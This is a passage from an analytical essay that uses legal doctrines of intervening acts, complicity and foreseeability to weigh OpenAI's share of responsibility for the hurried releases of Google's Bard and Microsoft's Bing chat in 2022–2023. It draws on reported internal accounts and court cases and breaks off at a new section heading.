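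Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended a meeting at which Walker spoke to the council. She later described it to her staff, and the New York Times reviewed a recording. According to Gennai, Walker told the executives that releasing AI was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and said, "Let's get in line." He wanted them to speed up AI projects, though some said they would maintain safety standards. The Times published this account in April 2023, in a report based on internal documents and interviews with 15 current and former Microsoft and Google employees. Communications Today reprinted the report as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

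Google called its fast-track review process the "Green Lane". It pressed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects faster. According to slides described by Khaleej Times, Google would also find ways for AI teams to review their own work and would "recalibrate" how much risk it would take. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the search chatbot. For other products, Google planned to curb hateful or false output without trying to prevent it altogether. Lily Lin, a spokesperson, replied that Google was continuing to test its technology internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe".

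Bloomberg gave more detail in April, drawing on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Google scores its products for readiness in several categories. In December, Gennai told her group that products would still have to score 100 per cent on child safety, but that 80 or 85 per cent on "fairness", Google's word for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's republication of the article, also reports that Google's leaders decided the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

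Employees then tested Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third said its advice on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that asked Google not to launch Bard. In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

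Gennai disputes part of this. She told the New York Times that, because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' job to say whether to proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who had approved a limited launch with further training, guardrails and disclaimers. Brian Gabriel, another Google spokesman, said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

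The two newspapers relied heavily on anonymous employees, some of whom had left Google unhappily. But the recording supports the account of Walker's meeting, screenshots support the employees' verdicts on Bard, and Gennai does not deny that she changed the document. The evidence about her motive is the weakest.

### Losing revenue

ChatGPT threatened Google in the everyday sense. Google's search business was worth $149 billion, and D. Sivakumar, a former Google research director, told the New York Times that the company was in "a moment of significant vulnerability". But he added that Google had overcome earlier challenges and could use its own AI to stay competitive.

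In the narrower legal sense, a person threatens you by saying that he will harm you unless you do what he wants. OpenAI made no demand of Google and had nothing obvious to gain from Bard. Satya Nadella's remark that Microsoft had "made them dance" comes closer to a demand, but he was boasting about Google's response, not threatening to punish Google for failing to respond. Google feared losing customers to a better product, which is a harm that competitors are entitled to inflict.

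A critic might reply that what matters is how bad the alternative was, not whether anyone made a demand, since Shepherd made none of Ryal. This is a better argument, but it requires a distinction between having a costly option and having no option. Suppose a restaurant loses customers to a new place across the road. It can lower its prices, improve the food, or save money by cleaning the kitchen less often. The new restaurant has made all three more attractive, and the owner may lose a lot of money if he does nothing, but he can't say that he had to clean the kitchen less often.

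Google also had ways to respond without weakening its reviews. It already offered LaMDA to a small number of people and could have expanded that trial gradually. It could have announced a chatbot and released it once the reviewers were satisfied, or hired more reviewers to do the same checks faster. Instead, its responsible AI team lost at least three members in January, including its head of governance and programmes, as part of about 12,000 job cuts. Google would probably have protected that team if it had been lowering its standards reluctantly and only because it had no choice.

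Google's revenue was also in much less immediate danger than Ryal's stock, because in December 2022 Google was worried about what chatbots might do to search over the following years. Responding quickly was not obviously the only way to protect the company, since the error in Bard's advertisement helped send Alphabet's shares down.

### The duty to shareholders

Pichai could also say he had a duty to Alphabet's shareholders. The officer in *Pagett* had a legal duty too, which is one reason his shot did not break the chain of causation.

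Alphabet is a Delaware company, and its directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. But under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts generally do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. A board that delayed a chatbot because the company's own reviewers thought it dangerous could easily have defended that decision. Page and Brin also controlled a majority of the votes, so other shareholders could not have replaced the board for moving too slowly.

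Google's own history also suggests that it chose freely. In 2020 it announced Meena, a chatbot similar to Bard, and then judged it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to the New York Times. Its directors had the same legal duties then as when it released Bard. ChatGPT changed what Google's leaders thought would be good for the company, but no law required them to change their minds.

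Even a strict duty to make money would be a poor excuse for harming somebody else. A haulage firm owes its shareholders a return, but that does not allow it to put off repairing its lorries' brakes. The officer's duty was different because it was to protect the public from Pagett. Duties to shareholders do not make a company's choices unfree. If they did, nearly everything a company did for profit would be unfree, and blame for it would pass to whichever competitor had last put it under pressure.

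### What waiting would have cost

The strongest version of the excuse is that a short delay would have ruined Google. Many people in the industry believed being first was decisive. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that the first company to introduce a product in a new field wins in the long term and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing on its devices. If so, Google had a specific loss to fear.

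Google, however, did well even though OpenAI launched first and Microsoft launched before Bard opened to the public. If Schillace was right, Google had already lost by then. *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026), a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported Google's statement that the number of people regularly using Gemini, Bard's successor, had more than doubled in a year to 900 million. Lake (2025), an editor at Fortune, reported Pichai's view that one company need not win everything and that all the major technology companies would do well out of AI.

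In December 2022 nobody knew how quickly people would abandon search, so it is not entirely fair to judge Google in hindsight. Gemini's success also came after the early release of Bard, and Google may have learned things from Bard's users that it could not have learned otherwise. Waiting might have done it some harm. But there is little reason to think that a delay of months would have ruined a company with Google's money, researchers and established products. Anthropic, which had far less of all three, held back its chatbot Claude in 2022.

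Pichai's recollections also make it hard to describe Google as desperate. At a conference in 2025, he credited OpenAI with launching first and said Google had been cautious because it faced greater "reputational risk". He recalled that YouTube, which Google later bought, had come "out of nowhere" while Google was building its own video search. According to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, he also said that when ChatGPT launched he was "excited because I knew the window had shifted".

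He seems to have meant that the public would now accept a kind of product from Google that it would not have accepted before. This fits Bloomberg's report that Google's leaders hoped the word "experiment" would make people more forgiving. On that reading, ChatGPT gave Google an opportunity as well as a fright, and Google was more like the people kicking Blackstone's football than like Ryal. But chief executives do not like to admit that a small competitor frightened them, and Pichai had three years to improve his account. The order he gave in December 2022 is better evidence, and it suggests considerable alarm. People often make free choices while they are worried, however, and Google had other options that would have hurt it but that it could have borne, so its choice was free by Hart and Honoré's test.

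### Whether the choice was deliberate and informed

Sunil Sharan, a former manager at General Electric, called Google's response "a case study in executive panic" in Fortune (2026), and wrote that Pichai had let Altman dictate Google's plans. Sharan's article is an opinion piece, but panic would matter if he were right, because a person in a real panic, like the woman who jumped from the car in *Roberts*, hardly deliberates at all.

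Nine days is a short time for a large company to change direction, but Google then took three more months to release Bard. In that time it consulted its founders, reviewed product plans, redesigned its review process, ran internal tests and heard objections. After that much deliberation, Google can't easily claim that it panicked. Some of the deliberation may have been for show, since Walker told the council to get in line, but that shows only that Pichai had already made up his mind, which was still a deliberate choice.

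Google meant to release AI products sooner and approve them faster, but it did not mean Bard to give anyone dangerous advice. Under Hart and Honoré's test, then, the faster release and lighter review were deliberate, while Bard's errors were an accepted side effect. Pichai's remark about the window suggests that Google also meant to exploit the situation OpenAI had created, as the test requires.

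It is harder to assess how well informed Google was, because different people there knew different things. Thousands of employees had seen the message asking Google not to launch Bard, and Gennai's group had already documented that chatbots could produce false information and hurt users who became attached to them. Google's own analysis also found that its tools were worse at identifying hateful, sexual and violent content than OpenAI's tools, going by OpenAI's own figures for them. But the senior leaders who approved the release may have read a risk evaluation from which Gennai had removed the reviewers' main conclusion.

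If the two people who described Gennai's changes are right, the leaders knew that Bard had faults and that their staff had written about them, but may not have known that the reviewers assigned to assess it thought it unfit for release. If Gennai is right, the leaders received a longer list of risks than the reviewers had written, but still no recommendation, because she thought the reviewers should not have made one. In either case, the leaders could have asked whether the reviewers thought Bard was fit for release. They had reason to suspect that people below them would hesitate to bring bad news, because Pichai had ordered the haste and Walker had told the council what the priority was.

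A firm's choice counts as informed by what its staff know, even if it discourages them from passing that on. Otherwise it could excuse itself by running its reviews badly. Google's choice was informed about the risks to Bard's users, because its own staff had documented them. It was much less informed about the wider effects of a race between AI companies, which nobody could have predicted with confidence that winter.

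### Recklessness or haste

Google was reckless only if the risk it took was unjustified. Overruling its own reviewers is not enough to show that, because a manager can overrule a reviewer without doing anything wrong. Reviewers look for reasons to delay, and if their recommendations were always final, they would be running the company.

The warnings about Bard were serious, and two concerned people dying. Releasing it in March rather than some months later mostly benefited Google. On the other hand, Google limited access and warned users, and some employees thought that it had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The public could already get bad advice from ChatGPT, which by then had an estimated 100 million monthly users, so another unreliable chatbot probably added little danger. It added some, because people are used to trusting what Google tells them. On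 balance, the release looks hasty and perhaps negligent, but not reckless.

Google's changes to its review process are stronger evidence of recklessness. Employees responsible for safety and ethics told Bloomberg that Google had instructed them not to get in the way of the new AI tools or try to kill them. If that is accurate, Google decided to accept risks before anyone had identified them, and made it less likely that anyone would. Google could answer that it lowered only some standards, since it kept the one for child safety at 100 per cent and openly discussed how far to relax the one for fairness. On that account, it seems to have weighed the risks rather than ignored them. But it could weigh them only if its reviewers were free to report them, and according to Insurance Journal, some had concluded that speaking up was futile.

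Under Moore's version of the rule, then, Google's decision probably relieves OpenAI of responsibility for Google weakening its reviews, but not for what Bard told its users. That is awkward for OpenAI's defenders, who would most like to clear it of blame for the errors people saw.

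## Whether Microsoft was an independent decider or OpenAI's partner

Google had no dealings with OpenAI over Bard, so its decision at least looks like a separate, later act. Microsoft's decision to release Bing chat looks quite different, because by February 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, including the one that wrote Bing's replies. Anyone who excuses OpenAI because Microsoft chose freely has to explain how such a close partner could be an outsider.

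### What the two companies shared

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The first investment led to a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences and societal norms’*). In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an earlier model. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a $92 billion return.

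The memo came up in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued over its change from a charity to a business. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

The companies also built Bing chat together. In Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of search, wrote that OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022 and that his team built a system called Prometheus around it. When someone asks a question, Prometheus runs a series of Bing searches, and the model composes an answer from the results, with links to the pages. So OpenAI's model wrote the replies, while Microsoft supplied the search results and designed the product. In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the model was an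 early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had just announced, and that Bing's testers had been using it for five weeks (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft and OpenAI even shared some of the safety checks. In a paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies set up in 2021 to review new models before release. The board reviewed GPT-4. Before the Bing preview, the companies also worked together on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then tested the finished chatbot, a check it treats as its own responsibility.

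Altman came to the launch on 7 February. According to O'Brien, he said the new Bing looked "fantastic" and that one reason for the partnership was to get OpenAI's technology "into the hands of millions of people".

The two companies still had separate interests. The Wall Street Journal called the partnership an "open relationship". It reported that the companies' sales teams sometimes pitched to the same customers and that OpenAI had discussed licences with other search engines. Communications Today reported that Microsoft's ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had used to train its systems, though Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said key people had access to it.

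ChatGPT was not a joint project. According to the Journal, OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice that it would start public testing. Some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing, and employees feared that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing.

OpenAI's directors may have had less warning than Microsoft. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified at Musk's trial that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. But in the Journal's account, too, OpenAI's management chose to launch ChatGPT. Microsoft paid for much of the research behind ChatGPT and learned of the plan in advance, but that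 is not the same as planning the launch with OpenAI.

### Microsoft's reasons for wanting a chatbot

Microsoft had been worrying about its position in AI for years. In 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email with the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI", which became public through the American government's antitrust case against Google. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, reported that Scott had become "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. He thought Microsoft was several years behind in machine learning scale, and said it had needed about six months to train one model because its infrastructure was inadequate. Nadella copied in the chief financial officer and replied that this was "why I want us to do this". Microsoft first invested in OpenAI that year.

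In his email, Scott named OpenAI alongside Google's laboratories as an organisation whose ambition had impressed him, which complicates the usual story that Microsoft was simply chasing Google. By April 2022 Nadella was worried about OpenAI too, and wrote to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* explains that IBM built the personal computer in the 1980s but bought its operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, which went on to overtake it.

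Microsoft had at least two reasons to put OpenAI's technology into Bing quickly. It wanted to catch up with Google, and it needed to get something out of a partner it had come to depend on. Both reasons predated ChatGPT. This seems to help OpenAI, since one of Moore's conditions is that the later actor has a motive the initiator did not supply. But Microsoft responded to its worry about Google by paying OpenAI for help. That puts OpenAI in the position of a locksmith whom a shopkeeper hires to get him into a competitor's premises, and who can't excuse himself by pointing out that the grudge was the shopkeeper's.

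### Whether ChatGPT hastened Bing chat

Microsoft was planning a chatbot for Bing months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT did not cause it to build one. According to the New York Times report that Communications Today reprinted, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft raised concerns in about May 2022. They wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could fill Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and erode the factual basis of modern society. Some thought a search engine was an especially bad place for a chatbot. Ribas dated the idea for the new Bing to the summer of 2022, when his team saw OpenAI's model, so either Microsoft had plans for a chatbot before then or one of the dates is imprecise.

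Nadella decided that summer that the technology was ready and pushed every product team at Microsoft to adopt it. He had tried the new model, asking it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then write the result in English letters.

It is harder to say whether ChatGPT made Microsoft release Bing chat sooner. The Times reported, from interviews with current and former employees and from internal documents, that ChatGPT's success had made Microsoft and Google more willing to take risks with their ethical guidelines. Schillace, the Microsoft executive who thought a lead of a few weeks could matter, also wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. But he wrote that in March 2023, after Bing chat was out, so his email is better evidence of the mood at Microsoft that spring than of the reasons for the February launch. The Times does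 not say what launch date Microsoft had in mind before ChatGPT appeared, and without that date nobody can tell how much earlier the launch came.

Some of the haste at Microsoft seems to have begun before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In October, the company moved most members of Ethics and Society, once one of its largest groups working on the ethics of technology, to other teams, so that change can't have been a response to ChatGPT. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it hurried to launch. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March, though Crampton said hundreds of employees were still working on ethics. Five current and former employees also said that Microsoft had not consistently enforced its responsible AI guidelines.

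Microsoft had become more cautious because of Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users taught it to post racist messages. Microsoft then said that it should test AI in public "with great caution", as HeraldNet's *Worse than wrong, Microsoft’s ‘Sydney’ is too convincing* recalled. Bing chat departed from that caution. ChatGPT may have encouraged this by showing that millions of people would tolerate a chatbot that made things up, and it probably hastened the release somewhat. But Microsoft had the model, the motive and a product in development, and its ethics staff were already losing influence.

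If Microsoft was OpenAI's partner rather than an independent decider, critics have a stronger reason to blame OpenAI for Bing chat than that ChatGPT provoked Microsoft. OpenAI helped to make Bing chat, and that complaint would hold even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

### Acting in concert, complicity and supplying the means

The rule about intervening acts has always had an exception for people who help one another. In the example of the bracken fire, Hart and Honoré specified that the man with the petrol was not acting with the man who dropped the cigarette. If they had been acting together, the petrol would have been part of their joint act, and the man who dropped the cigarette could not have blamed it on someone else.

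People act in concert when they pursue a shared plan, even if the plan is neither friendly nor explicit. In *Bierczynski v Rogers* (1968), two men raced their cars along a public road in Delaware, and one of them hit an oncoming car. The court held both racers liable, including the one whose car hadn't hit anything. Neither could argue that the other's free decision to speed broke the causal link between his own driving and the crash, because they were racing together.

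Courts do not find a shared plan merely because two people cooperated. In *Kennedy*, the House of Lords held that Bosque alone had chosen to inject himself with the heroin, rejecting the Court of Appeal's view that he and Kennedy had acted together in injecting it. On the Lords' view, a shared plan has to cover the harmful act, not just the preparations for it.

By that standard, OpenAI and Microsoft acted in concert to build a chatbot for Bing and release it to the public. The money, the model, the joint testing and Altman's appearance at the launch are all evidence of this. It is less clear that they agreed to release it in February, with the training it had by then. A defender of OpenAI could say that the release was like Bosque's injection, because OpenAI prepared the model and Microsoft chose when to use it. Microsoft also ran the preview and decided who could join.

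Complicity does not require such a plan. An accomplice is someone who knowingly helps or encourages another person to do wrong, like the man in Williams's example who supplies a burglar's crowbar. An intervening act is no defence to a charge of complicity, because complicity always involves someone else making the final choice.

However, a person can be an accomplice only if somebody else did wrong. Kennedy could not be an accomplice to Bosque's death because Bosque had committed no crime by injecting himself. Likewise, someone who thinks Microsoft behaved reasonably can't accuse OpenAI of complicity in what Microsoft did. Critics who make that accusation must judge Microsoft as harshly as OpenAI's defenders had to judge Google in the earlier argument.

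Supplying the means is the most common way of becoming an accomplice, but it can also be careless in itself. Suppose someone lends his car to a friend who is plainly drunk, and the friend runs over a cyclist. The friend's choice to drive can hardly excuse the lender, because the danger that he would drive was the reason not to lend him the car. The charge here is that the lender himself was careless, and it would apply even if he had hoped the friend would sleep in the car instead of driving.

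Microsoft was a sophisticated company with its own engineers and lawyers, and was capable of making its own decisions. OpenAI could normally expect such a customer to test a product properly before releasing it. Whether it could expect that in early 2023 depends on what OpenAI knew.

### OpenAI's warning over Bing

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had advised Microsoft early that year to go more slowly. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI's team warned that Bing's chatbot would run on an unreleased version of GPT-4 that had not had more training, and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time. Microsoft released the chatbot anyway, and users got the kind of replies OpenAI had described. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* called the warning "prescient". A Microsoft spokesperson told TheWrap that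 the company did not comment on rumours or speculation (*Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*).

The Journal's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI stood to benefit if people believed it had foreseen Bing's embarrassments. But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a similar account of an earlier episode, from a New Yorker investigation of April 2026. According to that investigation, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the joint safety board.

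Testimony at Musk's trial touched on that episode, but not very clearly. Natasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, testified that Altman had falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a launch in India without the board's review. The Next Web, which reported her testimony, identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, but OpenAI did not announce that model until November 2023, so the report may have confused two incidents. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not settle anything about Bing, since Musk had accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI to betray its charitable purpose, not of releasing a chatbot too early.

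If the Journal is right, OpenAI, which had made the model, warned Microsoft's leaders, whose own ethicists had raised objections months before. That would make Microsoft's choice very well informed, whereas Google's leaders may not have known that their reviewers wanted to stop Bard. The warning also makes it harder still to accept Scott's claim that nobody could have discovered Bing's problems in a laboratory, although OpenAI may have predicted only the general kind of trouble. Microsoft could reply that it limited the preview, filtered the chatbot's output and tested it repeatedly. Even so, its decision looks closer than Google's to recklessness, the sort of fault that Moore's version of the rule requires of a later actor.

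The same warning counts against OpenAI, because it shows that OpenAI knew of the danger while its model was going into the product. A supplier that knew nothing about its customer's plans would be much less to blame.

An English case, *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), is very similar. A haulier's driver filled his lorry at a colliery, and the Coal Board's weighbridge operator told him it was nearly four tons overweight. The driver said he would take the risk, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The driver then committed an offence by taking the overloaded lorry onto the road, and the court found the Coal Board guilty of aiding and abetting it. The operator had pointed out the extra weight and had nothing to gain from it, but he had knowingly supplied the ticket.

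Mr Justice Devlin, one of the judges, added that a man who hands over property that already belongs to somebody else is only doing what he must, and is not assisting in whatever the owner does next. The weighbridge operator could have refused, because the Coal Board owned the coal until he handed over the ticket. OpenAI is like the operator only if it could still have withheld the model.

The public evidence on whether Microsoft decided independently is mixed. Microsoft had early access to OpenAI's technology under their agreement, and it had held the new model since the summer of 2022. If its contract allowed it to put the model into Bing whenever it liked, a warning was perhaps all OpenAI could offer in early 2023. In that case, the criticism should fall on OpenAI's earlier decision to agree to those terms or to share a model it had not finished training. But the joint safety board existed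 to review models before either company deployed them, so OpenAI had at least a formal place to object. If the board approved the model for Bing, OpenAI's representatives took part in the decision. If Microsoft went around the board, as the New Yorker says it did in India, OpenAI had already seen that its partner would ignore its advice.

Altman's appearance at the launch makes OpenAI's position worse. A supplier that has lost an argument can stay away or repeat its objections in public. Altman praised the product and said he wanted millions of people to have the technology. He may have thought the remaining risk was acceptable, and Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI gave him strong reasons to be polite. But if OpenAI believed that Bing's users would get bizarre replies, it did not warn them.

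On balance, Microsoft decided for itself when to release Bing chat, and OpenAI did not want it released so soon. This is evidence against a shared plan to rush. OpenAI can still be accused of knowingly supplying the means, and that accusation is strongest for the replies that disturbed Bing's first users, a harm OpenAI had warned about.

### Making Google dance

Microsoft's launch also put pressure on Google, and Nadella wanted it to. In an interview with The Verge in the week of the event, he called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped Microsoft's moves would make it "come out and show that they can dance", as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI, by contrast, had described ChatGPT as a way of learning from users.

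The invitation had some effect. On the morning of Monday 6 February, a harried member of Google's communications staff phoned a Fast Company journalist to say that Google would announce a chatbot within a couple of hours. The journalist, whose account appears in Fast Company Middle East, had heard nothing about it before and connected the hurry with Microsoft's event the next day. HeraldNet went further, arguing in a column that Microsoft had forced Alphabet to release technology it would normally have kept private.

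That is too strong, as is Marcus's similar complaint, because Google had already declared its code red. O'Brien, writing on the day of the launch, attributed Bard to the pressure of ChatGPT's popularity. Microsoft's event probably explains why Google announced Bard on that Monday, but not why Google changed direction.

Whether OpenAI shares responsibility for this second provocation depends on the scope of its partnership with Microsoft. OpenAI wanted distribution, but it had no particular reason to want Google to rush out its own chatbot. English law now treats that kind of difference as important. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that someone who joins in one crime is not automatically guilty of a companion's further crime just because he foresaw it. The prosecution must show that he intended to assist or encourage the further crime, though his foresight can be evidence of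 that intent.

On that approach, OpenAI does not share the blame for Nadella's taunt just because it could have guessed that he would want to provoke Google. But the taunt was closely tied to OpenAI's work with Microsoft. Bing was a distant second to Google, so any serious plan to improve it was a plan to take Google's users, and OpenAI supplied the technology for it. OpenAI also stood to gain if the plan worked. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in April 2023 that "when we grow, it helps [OpenAI], and when they grow, it helps us", according to Engadget.

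OpenAI is therefore partly responsible for the pressure that Bing put on Google, though less so than Microsoft, which set the date and taunted Google. That pressure was also fairly modest, since Google was already hurrying. But OpenAI's defenders can't use Microsoft to distance OpenAI from Google's rush, because Google's response to Microsoft's product was partly a response to OpenAI's.

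## Provoking a response that others could expect

Google chose freely to hurry, and Microsoft decided for itself when to release Bing chat. By Hart and Honoré's test, Google's choice relieves OpenAI of much of the responsibility for Bard. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who wrote an early criticism of their book, thought the test should be how "expectable" the later act was, "whether voluntary or not". The more expectable it was, the less it weakens the first person's connection to the result. If he is right, step (3) of the defence of OpenAI is false as it stands, and showing that Google was free does little to defend OpenAI.

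### Feinberg's principle

Feinberg saw nothing mysterious in causing somebody to act voluntarily. A father who tells his children that it has snowed causes them to run to the window, and they run because they want to.

He did not define "expectable". In *Novus Actus and Beyond*, du Bois-Pedain infers from his examples that two sorts of reaction qualify. Some are what people generally do, as when a crowd runs from a fire. Others may be very odd, but the first person has special information that leads him to expect them, as when he knows that a friend will jump out of a boat to escape a wasp.

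Feinberg also spoke of one person "triggering" another's act, and compared easy trigger-pulls with hard ones. If a slight, everyday stimulus prompts someone to act, his temper or habits explain most of what he does. If it takes a powerful stimulus to make him do something he would otherwise almost certainly have resisted, the act is partly attributable to whoever supplied the stimulus, even though he still decided to do it. Du Bois-Pedain applies this to *Wallace*, where the acid attack explains the victim's decision to die far better than his character does.

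The principle and the image of the trigger sometimes conflict. Anyone who knows a hot-tempered man can expect him to lose his temper, so by the principle his outburst does little to reduce the provoker's blame. But his trigger is easy to pull, so by the image the outburst is mostly his own doing. Du Bois-Pedain says that a provoker who knew of the man's weakness and deliberately exploited it can't use that weakness as an excuse. Otherwise, she would weigh the two considerations on the facts of the case. This seems right, though it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever does the weighing.

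### A cautious firm pushed into haste

Google seems to have been hard to provoke. It had held back its earlier chatbots, and then it changed its whole agenda in nine days. If nothing less than a million people trying a rival's chatbot within five days could have moved Google, OpenAI deserves a fair share of the blame for Google's haste. Google would bear more of the blame if it had been a reckless company looking for an excuse to release its chatbot.

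Microsoft was more like that company. Before ChatGPT came out, it was already developing a chatbot for Bing and had broken up most of its ethics group, so there was not much left for ChatGPT to trigger. Feinberg's image therefore ties OpenAI more closely to Google's haste than to Microsoft's. If OpenAI deserves a larger share of the blame for Bing chat, it must be because it supplied the model.

But a defender can use Google's caution too. Somebody who knew Google's record in November 2022 might well have predicted that it would go on waiting, since the harder a company is to provoke, the less anyone expects it to respond. The critic can reply that what people expect depends on the stimulus as well as on the person. Even a man who never runs will run out of a burning house. That is true, but OpenAI's blame then depends on how big a stimulus it could expect ChatGPT to be. It was predictable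 that Google would react to a sensation, but also fairly predictable that it would ignore one more research preview.

Google probably did not rush out of fear alone. If Pichai also saw an opportunity, as he later recalled, Google was easier to provoke than its record suggests. Feinberg's image gives no way to tell how much of the haste came from alarm and how much from temptation.

### Escaped boys and squatters

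English judges had been using something like Feinberg's principle in claims for compensation, though they have never settled how likely the later act has to be. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers had taken a group of boys from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, to an island in Poole Harbour. The officers went to bed, and seven of the boys slipped away, took a yacht and damaged another. The boys acted deliberately, but the House of Lords held that the Home Office, which employed the officers, could be liable to the other yacht's owner. Lord Reid thought that a later human act breaks the chain of causation unless it was very likely to happen, as taking a boat was for boys who wanted to get off an island.

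*Lamb v Camden* (1981) had the opposite outcome. A council's contractors broke a water main outside a house in London, and the escaping water undermined the foundations. The tenant moved out, and squatters moved into the empty house and did about £30,000 of damage. The trial judge found that squatting was reasonably foreseeable but not likely, and the Court of Appeal refused to make the council pay for what the squatters did. Lord Denning treated this as a matter of policy and thought that the owner should have relied on her insurance. Lord Justice Oliver suggested that when the first party has no control over a stranger, a court might sometimes hold the first party liable only if the stranger's act was almost inevitable.

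The squatters were no freer than the boys, so freedom can't explain why the two cases were decided differently. The officers' job was to stop the boys from escaping, whereas the council wasn't in charge of the squatters. OpenAI had no more control over Google than the council had over the squatters, so Oliver would have held OpenAI responsible for Google's rush only if that rush had been very likely indeed. *Dorset Yacht* is therefore a poor precedent for the critic, even if the rush was as predictable as the theft of the boat.

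The two cases also differ in what made the first act careless. Officers who sleep while boys are in their charge are careless because the boys may run off and do damage. Breaking a water main is careless because of the flooding, and hardly at all because squatters may move in.

### Careless because of what others may do

American lawyers have made this difference into a rule. The American Law Institute, whose members are judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which are not legislation but which courts often follow. Open Casebook explains that under the Second Restatement of Torts, a later person's crime or negligence does not cut off the first person's liability if it was a foreseeable consequence of the first person's negligence, or if its likelihood was what made the first person negligent. The Third Restatement drops the word "superseding",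 the term for a later act that cuts off liability, but reaches much the same results.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) examined the relevant sections of the 2005 draft in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*. Under section 19, a person's conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of somebody else. Under section 34, when a force of nature or another person's independent act also contributes to the harm, the careless person is liable only for harm that results from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious".

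The drafters' example is a car that stalls on a railway line because its manufacturer built it badly. In one version, a vicious train driver has plenty of time to stop but deliberately runs the car over. In another, a sinkhole opens under the car and swallows it. Under section 34, the manufacturer escapes liability for the same reason in both versions, because a risk so freakish was not part of what made the car's construction careless. The train driver's malice matters only because it makes his act hard to foresee. The fact that he acted freely has no special effect, so on this point the drafters side with Feinberg against Hart and Honoré.

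Du Bois-Pedain gives a good reason for tying responsibility to foresight. A result is one of a person's reasons for not doing something only if he could have been expected to foresee it.

Under section 34, as under *Hughes*, OpenAI can't be held responsible for the rush merely because ChatGPT told people falsehoods. A critic who relies on sections 19 and 34 has to show that the launch was careless because it was likely to lead other companies to act carelessly.

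Almost anyone could have predicted that Google would answer a popular chatbot with one of its own, but it was harder to predict that Google would lower its pass marks for fairness and press its reviewers to approve products faster. A rule in California's courts, set out in Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, allows for some of this uncertainty. A later negligent act does not relieve the first person of responsibility if it was a "normal response to a situation created by the defendant's conduct" and was not "extraordinarily negligent". Google's release of Bard was hasty and perhaps negligent, but hardly extraordinarily so, and it probably would not have relieved OpenAI of responsibility in California. However, the rule applies only if the first person was negligent, and OpenAI's defenders deny that OpenAI was.

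### The radio station's contest

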